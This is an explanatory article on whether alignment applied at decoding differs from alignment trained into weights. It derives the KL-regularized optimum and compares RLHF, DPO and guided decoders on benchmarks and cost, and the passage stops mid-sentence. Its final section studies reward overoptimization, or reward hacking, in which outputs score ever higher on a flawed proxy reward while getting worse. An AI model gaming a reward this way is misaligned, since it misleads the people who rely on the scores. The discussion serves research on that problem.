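# Does alignment imposed at decoding differ in kind from alignment trained into weights?

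## Two ways to reach the same target distribution

Aligning a language model means bringing what it writes closer to what people want, such as useful answers with fewer insults and invented facts. Broadly, developers can either train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how the network computes), or leave the weights alone and use a second model to score candidate outputs during generation. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Methods that act during generation are called guided decoding or inference-time alignment.

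Alignment imposed at decoding and alignment trained into weights are engineered very differently, but in their standard mathematical form they target the same probability distribution over responses. Whether the choice between them matters beyond convenience and cost depends on what that distribution is and on the prompts for which each method can be expected to reach it.

### Generating text and scoring it

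A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So a network with fixed weights defines, for every prompt $x$, a distribution $p(y \mid x)$ over complete responses $y$, and decoding is the procedure that draws a response from it.

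The model's probabilities come from pretraining. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes how developers adjust the weights to make a huge body of text as probable as possible, one next token at a time. The resulting model imitates that text, and internet text contains plenty of abuse, falsehood and private information that nobody wants an assistant to reproduce.

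A reward model supplies the missing judgment. It is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. To build one, developers collect comparisons in which a person (or another AI system) picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then fit the scores so that the gap between them predicts the choice. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

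$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

A gap of 1 thus corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

RLHF uses a reward model to train the language model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the standard recipe in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example responses, then train the reward model. In the third stage, the language model writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in early work mostly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. After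 many rounds, the finished model can generate text in the ordinary way, without the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the weights directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Guided decoding keeps the language model frozen and uses the reward model whenever the system generates a response. The simplest version, best-of-N, samples N complete responses, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. Finer-grained versions reweight individual tokens as the response is generated. These need a value function, which estimates how well a partial response is likely to turn out, as in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026).

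"Base model" here means the model before the alignment step in question, whether it has only been pretrained or has also had some fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats any guided decoding procedure as a map from the base model's distribution to a new one. This view is useful because a frozen network plus a selection rule, judged by its outputs, is just another language model, and we can compare its distribution with that of a network trained with RLHF.

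### The objective and its solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if the only goal is to maximize average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie for the top. This problem is separate from errors in the reward model, because it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

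The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution $q$ and the base distribution $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a given prompt, the KL-regularized objective is then

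$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price, in units of reward, of each nat of movement.

This problem has an exact solution. The short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) fixes one prompt and rewrites the objective until it becomes a single KL divergence. Start by writing the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, which changes nothing but lets it go inside the same logarithm as the penalty:

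$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one over all responses. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z \pi^*$ for the denominator gives

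$$J(q) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on $q$. The KL divergence cannot be negative and reaches zero only when $q = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer, and the highest value that the objective can take is $\beta \log Z(x)$. (The argument assumes that $Z(x)$ is finite, which is automatic if the reward has an upper limit.)

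The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace it to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, lists statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning among the fields that found it independently.

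What the target looks like depends heavily on $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this visible by comparing two responses, because the awkward constant $Z$ then cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}$$

Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds the base model gave them, at any $\beta$. If their rewards differ, the odds shift exponentially with the difference. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. The exact solution to the objective can therefore be nearly deterministic. A very large $\beta$ leaves the base model almost unchanged. A response with zero probability under the base model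 keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

Training and decoding are two ways of approximating $\pi^*$ once it has been defined. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF and DPO as approximating $\pi^*$ by fine-tuning, and guided decoding as approximating it by steering generation with the reward model.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule updates a prior distribution in proportion to how well each possibility accounts for the evidence. Here the base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ supplies the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

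In their appendix, they assume that rewards are never positive and treat $e^{r(x,y)}$ as the probability that response $y$ is acceptable. For example, if $r$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 1$ is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Assuming non-positive rewards loses little generality, since subtracting a constant from every reward changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$.

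Statisticians have two kinds of methods for approximating a posterior they cannot compute directly, and Korbak and colleagues match each to a kind of alignment. Variational inference searches a family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. RLHF does this by adjusting the network's weights, with each setting of the weights giving one distribution in the family. Sampling methods, which include guided decoding, produce draws that resemble draws from the posterior without building an explicit model of it. Later work uses this correspondence to design new methods. *ETS* (2026) samples from the RLHF optimum at test time without training the language model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel, periodically dropping the unpromising ones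 and duplicating the promising ones. With an exact value function, the distribution of its samples approaches the posterior as the number of attempts grows.

The most useful part of the Bayesian view for comparing the two methods is probably its distinction between two sorts of failure. Developers can choose the wrong target, because the reward model misjudges what people want, or they can choose a good target and fail to reach it. If RLHF and guided decoding use the same base model, reward model and $\beta$, they share any error in the target. On prompts where both reach that target, neither can be safer than the other.

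In practice, training can depart from this picture. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that some standard ways of coding the KL penalty produce biased gradients. One of these, popularized by the widely used algorithm GRPO, therefore does not optimize the intended objective. Developers have also begun to leave the penalty out. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists recent recipes for tool-using agents that omit it, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and notes that the equivalence with $\pi^*$ holds only when the penalty is present. A model trained with $\beta = 0$ and a guided decoder with $\beta > 0$ have different targets, so a gap between them in an experiment may reflect only that difference.

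The obstacle at decoding is computation. Wang and colleagues note that finding $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for all but very short text, so practical decoders have to approximate.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a vague one (A), a decent one (B) and an excellent one (C). The base model mostly gives the vague one. Set $\beta = 1$.

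| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | Shared optimum | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.749 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fifth column is the fourth divided by its total, $Z \approx 1.749$. Answer C is about four times as likely as before but still less likely than A, because its reward advantage of 2 multiplies its odds against A by only 7.4, and the base model favored A by 14 to 1. The two would be equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.76$.

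The average reward rises from 0.35 under the base model to 0.81, and the KL divergence is about 0.25 nats, so the objective is about 0.56, which matches $\log Z$ as expected. The unchanged base model scores 0.35. Always giving answer C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, so it scores about −1.0.

Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability $0.70^4 \approx 0.24$. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$, and B gets the remaining 0.57. The average reward is 0.95, higher than the target's, but the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, so the objective is only 0.48. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.76 gives an optimum that is also 0.46 nats from the base model but has an average reward of 0.99. Best-of-4 gets slightly less reward at the same divergence, so it isn't equivalent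 to using a smaller $\beta$.

No other N reproduces the target in this example either. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. If C's reward rises from 2 to 100, the shared optimum puts almost all its probability on C, but best-of-4 still returns C 19% of the time.

For best-of-N in general there is a convenient bound on how far it can move from the base model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}N \,\|\, p) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

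For N = 4 the right-hand side is about 0.64, while the actual value is 0.46. Researchers long treated this expression as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when each individual response is so improbable that N draws almost never repeat one, as is usual for long free-form answers. But with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. A graph that plots reward against this formula may therefore overstate how much divergence best-of-N needs to reach a given reward.

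Soft best-of-N is one simple way to approximate $\pi^*$ better than plain best-of-N does. It picks one of the N draws at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, instead of always returning the top scorer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its KL divergence from $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Here $\beta$ sets the target distribution and N controls how closely the decoder approximates it, whereas in plain best-of-N, N determines both.

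The toy problem also has an exact method, rejection sampling, which draws one answer, keeps it with probability $e^{r - 2}$ (2 being the highest reward), and otherwise starts again. Every answer it keeps is an exact sample from $\pi^*$, and it needs about 4.2 draws on average, only slightly more than best-of-4. But it scales badly. If every response that the base model is at all likely to write scores $10\beta$ below the highest reward, rejection sampling needs around 22,000 draws on average.

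### What would count as a difference in kind

Suppose both methods succeeded completely, so that the RLHF model and the guided decoder each drew responses from $\pi^*$ for every possible prompt. No benchmark or adversarial prompt could then distinguish them, because such tests rely only on responses, and both systems' responses would follow the same distribution. Any remaining difference would have to lie in the network's internal computation, in how easily someone could undo the alignment, or in cost.

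RLHF needs a long training run, after which the model uses as much compute per response as the base model, while best-of-4 generates four responses for each one it returns.

Two networks can differ internally even when their outputs are identical. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this in small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its color, so that one picture displays a network's behavior on all its inputs. An open-ended evolutionary search had produced a network that draws a skull, and the researchers trained another network by ordinary gradient descent to draw precisely the same skull. The evolved network was much more orderly inside, whereas the trained one had split related functions into disconnected pieces. When the researchers varied individual weights, networks of the orderly sort were far better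 at changing one underlying feature of the image at a time. So two systems with identical behavior can respond differently to later modification. The result shows that this is possible in toy networks, but it doesn't establish anything about RLHF.

Complete success on every prompt is not what training aims at, though. The derivation of $\pi^*$ treats each prompt separately, but nobody can run RLHF on all prompts. As Beirami and colleagues remark in a footnote, in practice one can only solve the problem on average over a set of prompts. The objective contains no term for a prompt outside that set. What the model does there depends on how the changes to its weights happen to carry over. Guided decoding has no such set on the language model's side. When a new prompt arrives, the decoder draws candidates for that prompt and scores them, so an exact decoder would sample from $\pi^*$ there too.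 (Whether the reward model's scores deserve trust on an unfamiliar prompt is another matter, since the reward model also learned from finite data.)

Other machine learning research gives more general reasons to take this asymmetry seriously. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents cases from computer vision, medical imaging and language processing in which one training procedure can yield many models that perform equally well on data like the training data but behave very differently in deployment. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) offers a closer parallel. It studies image models in which a network learns to carry out Bayesian inference in one quick step, instead of solving the problem afresh for each image. When the researchers replaced the network's answers on test images with inference optimized on those images,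 most of the overfitting disappeared. RLHF is a learned shortcut in roughly the same sense. The parallel is a reason to look for a gap in language models, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be or whether it would be harmful.

The comparison holds the base model, the reward model, $\beta$ and the set of training prompts fixed. A difference between the RLHF model and the guided decoder is a *difference in kind* if it would remain even if the RLHF model matched $\pi^*$ on every training prompt and the decoder sampled from $\pi^*$ without error. It is a difference in degree if it would vanish as both approximations improved. By this test, the gap between best-of-4 and the target in the toy example is a difference in degree.

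The criterion holds the training prompts fixed because no finite collection covers every prompt, and better optimization on a fixed collection does not determine behavior on other prompts. One can object, with some justification, that behavior on unfamiliar prompts is also a matter of degree, because developers could always add more training prompts. Anyone who instead requires a match on all possible prompts will count generalization as a difference of degree and keep only internals, removability and cost as candidates for a difference in kind.

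Four comparisons bear on the question. The first is generalization, or how each method behaves on prompts unlike those used in training. The second is robustness, or how each holds up as it optimizes harder against an imperfect reward model. The third is what changes inside the network when alignment is trained into the weights, since guided decoding leaves the language model's weights untouched. The fourth is how much effort it takes to get the unaligned behavior back. Anyone who holds the base model's weights can remove guided decoding by running the model without the reward model, but only experiments can show how much work it takes to undo training.

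## Guided decoding against PPO and DPO on familiar prompts

On prompts like those used in training, RLHF and guided decoding can target the same distribution. When they do, a gap between their results means that at least one has failed to reach it. Published comparisons sometimes show a large gap. Which method performs better depends on the decoder, the quality of the trained model it is compared with, and how the researchers measured performance.

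### What an exact decoder would need

The shared optimum is a distribution over whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write the optimum's probability for the next token as a ratio. The numerator adds up the probabilities of all responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, and the denominator does the same for the text so far alone. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

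$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \exp\left(\frac{V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $y_{\le t}$ includes the new token, and $V$ is the exact value function,

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \sum_z p(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \, e^{r(x,\, y_{\le t} z)/\beta}$$

where the sum runs over every possible completion $z$. For a finished response $V$ is just the reward. For an empty one it is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

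An exact decoder would multiply the base probability of each candidate token by $e^{V/\beta}$ and rescale. Like $Z(x)$, $V$ is hard to compute because it requires a sum over possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible sequences for the next ten tokens alone. Practical decoders therefore replace $V$ with something easier to compute, and much of the difference between them is in what they use.

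### Controlled Decoding

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a network, the prefix scorer, in one of two ways to predict the average reward that a partial response would earn if the base model wrote the rest without guidance.

In the simpler version, the base model completes a response, the reward model scores it, and training pushes the scorer's prediction after every token toward that final score. Each score is a noisy target, because another completion of the same prefix might have scored higher or lower, but the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average score across completions. The other version, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's average reward equals the average reward of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It trains the prediction for each prefix to match the weighted average of the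 predictions for its extensions, and the prediction for a complete response to match the reward model's score. CD-Q can learn from existing responses, but it still needs the base model's probabilities to compute the weighted average.

The decoder then samples each token in proportion to its base probability times $e^{\text{average}/\beta}$. This solves a KL-regularized problem one token at a time, which Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge is more restrictive than solving it for the whole response. The average treats guidance as stopping after the next token, whereas $V$ accounts for guidance through the end of the response.

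An example from Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, shows how much this can matter. After one prefix, the base model writes an ending worth 6 or an ending worth −6, with equal probability. After another, it always writes an ending worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favors the second prefix. At $\beta = 1$ the exact values are about 5.3 and 4, so the shared optimum favors the first. (Above $\beta \approx 3$ the exact values also favor the second.)

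Rashid and colleagues conclude that the value function shouldn't depend on the base model, because the base model is what needs improving. Their decoder, FaRMA, is meant to score each prefix by its best possible completion. That score makes sense for pure reward maximization, and $V$ approaches it as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. But at any larger $\beta$, the shared optimum depends on the base model. Suppose a prefix has a one-in-a-million chance of an ending with a reward of 6 and otherwise leads to a reward of −6. Its best completion has a reward of 6, but at $\beta = 1$ the prefix's exact value is about −5.8.

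Mudgal and colleagues compared their decoders with PPO, DPO and best-of-N on a small PaLM 2 model. In the cleanest experiment, the reward was a function of response length, so the reward model could not be wrong. Token-by-token guidance produced longer responses than PPO or DPO at the same KL divergence, and best-of-N also beat PPO. The shared optimum has the highest average reward possible at a given divergence, so the trained models must have fallen short of it by at least these margins.

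They also tried a blockwise decoder, which samples several candidate blocks of tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted value and continues from there. With six candidates per block, it roughly matched best-of-50 on length.

Results were weaker when the goal was helpful and harmless dialogue and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses. Token-by-token guidance improved little on the baselines. Blockwise guidance helped substantially but didn't match best-of-N. Poor value estimates are a likely reason, since the prefix scorers identified the preferred response in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model.

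### ARGS, LLMdoctor and the choice of metric

At each step, *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the most likely tokens under the base model (usually ten) and appends each to the text so far. It uses the reward model, rather than a learned value function, to score each fragment as if it were a finished response. It then picks the token with the highest weighted sum of language model score and reward.

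"ARGS: Alignment as Reward-Guided Search" compared its decoding method, ARGS, with PPO and DPO on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using OPT-1.3b as the base model and OPT-350m as the reward model. ARGS had an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. It also repeated itself less, with a diversity score of 0.322 against 0.247 and 0.096, and its responses were closer in meaning to the prompts. In a separate test, GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as PPO in 72% of comparisons. But the lead in reward over PPO was small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.10 predicts that ARGS would be preferred only 52.5% of the time.

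ARGS looks much worse in *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026). That study used LLaMA-7B and 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o comparing the responses. ARGS won 24.5% of its comparisons with DPO and tied 3.4%, for a score of about 26% with ties counted as half. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar score, 27%, in a nearly identical set-up with GPT-4 as judge.

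Shen and colleagues' decoder, which uses a small "doctor" model to steer a large frozen "patient", scored 61% against DPO. To find which tokens matter, they prompt the patient once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, then compare the probabilities it gives to each token of a response that people have rated. Tokens with a large difference receive a positive reward if people preferred the response and a negative one if they didn't. The doctor learns from these rewards under a loss that keeps its predictions consistent across every stretch of the response. Without that loss, the score against DPO drops to 53%.

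ARGS slightly beat DPO in one paper and lost badly in another, but the papers used different models, datasets and scorers. In the 2024 comparison, the average reward came from the same reward model that ARGS had consulted at every token. PPO had also trained against that model, but DPO had never used it.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reports results from an independent scorer. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, responses from the unguided Qwen3-1.7B base model averaged 1.81. ARGS guidance made them considerably worse, with an average of −9.57, but it raised the score on harmful requests from −6.47 to −3.51. With a token-level value model trained to guide decoding, the scores were 5.53 on AlpacaEval and 16.25 on harmful requests.

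Average rewards and win rates can also disagree when the models and prompts are the same. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS, a decoder that uses a reward model trained on prefixes, on dialogue. Its average reward was −0.88, against −0.79 for DPO, a gap well within the margin of error. Yet GPT-4 rated PARGS above DPO in only 27% of comparisons and rated 14% as ties. A few very high scores can raise an average without adding many wins, and GPT-4's ratings may also reflect qualities that the reward model doesn't measure.

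The comparison also depends on the strength of the trained baseline. On summarization with GPT2-large, Rashid and colleagues found that ARGS outscored DPO by 1.57 to 0.81. When the group repeated the task a year later with Llama 3.2, DPO led by 2.08 to 1.46. A weak PPO baseline may also help explain the 72% in the original ARGS paper, a figure that counts ties as full wins.

Neither metric directly measures distance from the shared optimum. In Rashid and colleagues' 2025 dialogue experiment, PPO and a decoder called CARDS had the same average reward, 1.92. But the average overlap among ten responses to the same prompt was 0.86 for CARDS and 0.42 for PPO, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two distributions that differ this much can't both be close to the same optimum.

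### Why whole-response reward models can misjudge prefixes

ARGS has a more basic problem than its metric. Rashid and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to incomplete ones, because the training loss contains no term for prefixes.

Suppose someone asks for dangerous instructions and every response has two tokens. The first is "Yes" or "No", and the second is a period or an exclamation mark. The base model begins with "Yes" 80% of the time. Responses beginning with "Yes" have a reward of 0, and those beginning with "No" have a reward of 2. At $\beta = 1$ the exact values of the two first tokens are also 0 and 2, so their weights are $0.8 \times 1$ and $0.2 \times 7.39$. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the shared optimum begins with "Yes" 35% of the time.

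A reward model could also score all four complete responses correctly but give 0 to both one-token prefixes. A decoder that samples with these scores still outputs "Yes" 80% of the time, because the reward arrives only with the second token, when both remaining options have the same score. If the reward model instead gave "Yes" a prefix score of 5 and "No" a score of 0, the decoder would output "Yes" 99.8% of the time. All three sets of prefix scores fit the training data equally well.

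A real reward model is less arbitrary than this, because the same network processes prefixes and full responses, and some of what it learns about full responses carries over to prefixes. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS raised average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding on HH-RLHF. But the carryover seems to weaken as responses get longer. Xu and colleagues report that ARGS produced gibberish on longer answers at its default reward weight of 1.5, and they had to lower it to 0.4.

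One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. For PARGS, Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in each preference pair to the same length and assume that the preferred response also has the better prefix. This raised the average reward on summarization from 1.57 for ARGS to 2.36, close to PPO's 2.41. However, they prove that the resulting token probabilities combine RLHF solutions for different prefix lengths, so the decoder doesn't sample from the single optimal policy for complete responses.

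Inherited labels also make an opening's score depend partly on which completions happened to be in the dataset, a problem the group itself pointed out in 2025. Suppose the best response shares its opening with two poor ones, and a mediocre rival loses to the best response but beats both poor ones. The shared opening then wins one comparison and loses two, so training gives it a lower score than the rival's opening, even though it leads to the best response.

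### GenARM's autoregressive reward model

Xu and colleagues instead make the reward model a language model in its own right. The reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model, $\pi_r$, gives to its tokens. Training uses ordinary preference pairs and pushes the sum higher for the preferred response. Since every token now has its own reward, the decoder can sample each one in proportion to

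$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Requiring rewards to be log-probabilities might seem to exclude some preferences, but their expressiveness theorem shows that it doesn't. For any reward $r$, define

$$\hat r(x, y) = \log \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}}$$

The fraction sums to one over all responses, so $\hat r$ is a log-probability. It differs from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, so it gives the same predicted preferences and the same optimum.

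This guarantee covers the rewards of whole responses, but it does not make the token-by-token decoder exact. An exact decoder would multiply each candidate's weight by another factor, $\sum_z p(z)\, \pi_r(z)^{1/\beta}$ over its possible completions, which measures how much the base model tends to continue with endings to which the reward model gives high probability. With $\beta = 1$ and two possible endings, the factor is about 0.98 if both models give 99% probability to the same ending, and about 0.02 if they give 99% to different endings. GenARM omits this factor, so it can overweight the second kind of opening relative to the first by a factor of about 50. Some other choice of $\pi_r$ would correct for this, but in general training on whole-response preferences doesn't lead to it.

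In practice GenARM did about as well as DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 51% against DPO and 69% against ARGS, and with GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 52% against DPO in tests by Shen and colleagues. But the two methods didn't have quite the same target. Xu and colleagues trained DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, while for GenARM they scaled the log-probabilities by 0.05 during training and used them unscaled at decoding, which amounts to $\beta = 0.05$ in the shared objective.

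### What guidance costs at inference

ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding usually run a second network once per candidate token, which means ten times for each token generated. FaRMA avoids this with a network that scores the entire vocabulary in one pass. CARDS generates short segments and resamples them until the reward passes a threshold, so it calls the reward model less often but the language model much more often. Rashid and colleagues tested all five methods on summarization, using a base model and a reward model of about a billion parameters each, and scored the outputs with a separate reward model.

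| Method | Language model calls per response | Reward or value model calls per response | Total time (minutes) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 | 1.56 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| PPO | – | – | 2 | 2.05 |
| DPO | – | – | 2 | 2.08 |

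On this task, FaRMA, the best decoder, generates text more slowly than the PPO and DPO models, but the three are indistinguishable in reward, given standard errors of about 0.15 to 0.2.

The overhead is quite different in other set-ups. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS took only 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding with OPT-2.7b. Much of the difference depends on the size of the base model relative to the reward model. In their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues estimate that ten reward model calls per token add 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT2-large but only 0.47 times for Llama-2-7b, which is about 20 times larger than its reward model. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the base model's computation, plus the scoring.

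Xu and colleagues timed how long each method took to generate 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model in each role. GenARM took 7.3 seconds and ARGS took 7.7. CARDS took 87 seconds, although it was faster than ARGS in the table above. Its speed depends on its reward threshold, which Rashid and colleagues set at DPO's average reward. Transfer-Q, which generates 20 more tokens after each candidate before scoring it, took 131 seconds. GenARM's reward model took about 3.4 hours to train, only 4% longer than a conventional one.

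Decoders can also save computation by intervening less often. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* describes a decoder that uses its value model only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. In most settings, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Quality usually peaked with between 20% and 80% of tokens steered, and steering every token sometimes made responses worse, probably because each intervention also introduces the value model's errors.

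With 20–40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched their official instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Llama 3 base models matched theirs on safety but trailed on helpfulness and honesty, which the researchers attribute to the base models' poor fluency. Better decoding alone may not close that gap, because even the shared optimum can only reweight outputs the base model can already produce.

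## What happens when an imperfect reward model is optimized harder

The quality of the target that RLHF and guided decoding share matters more as they get closer to it. A reward model scores some bad responses highly. Sampling more candidates, training for longer or lowering $\beta$ all push the output toward high scores, including the mistaken ones. *Overoptimization*, or *reward hacking*, occurs when the scores keep rising but the responses get worse. If one method were inherently more prone to overoptimization, that would be a strong reason to prefer the other.

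### One proxy, two optimizers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work starts from. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against the proxies, separately with best-of-N and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model, which neither method had access to.

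With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set the initial gold score to 0. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gains, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how fast the damage builds up. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$ and $b'$. By these formulas, best-of-N peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has lost all its gains at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. PPO peaks at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$ and has lost all its gains at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

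Gao and colleagues think the fall in gold score comes mostly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with gold scores and noise both normally distributed and equal in variance. Picking responses with high proxy scores would then partly mean picking those with high noise. Each extra point of proxy score would add only half a point of gold score on average, but the average gold score would never go down.

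Overoptimization can begin with only tens of samples. In a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues, best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16 when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is roughly the rate at which human raters disagree (cited in Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*).

### What "matched KL" can show

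In Gao and colleagues' experiment, PPO and best-of-N had different gold scores at the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve and to overoptimize. Best-of-N only picks among the initial model's own outputs, so its KL divergence grows with $\log N$. Each PPO step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may be irrelevant to reward. For example, a change in how the model uses punctuation increases KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard two methods have optimized.

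A gap at matched KL does still mean something. Take the shared optimum $\pi^*$ whose KL divergence from the base model equals that of some other system $q$. The identity that proved $\pi^*$ optimal then reduces to

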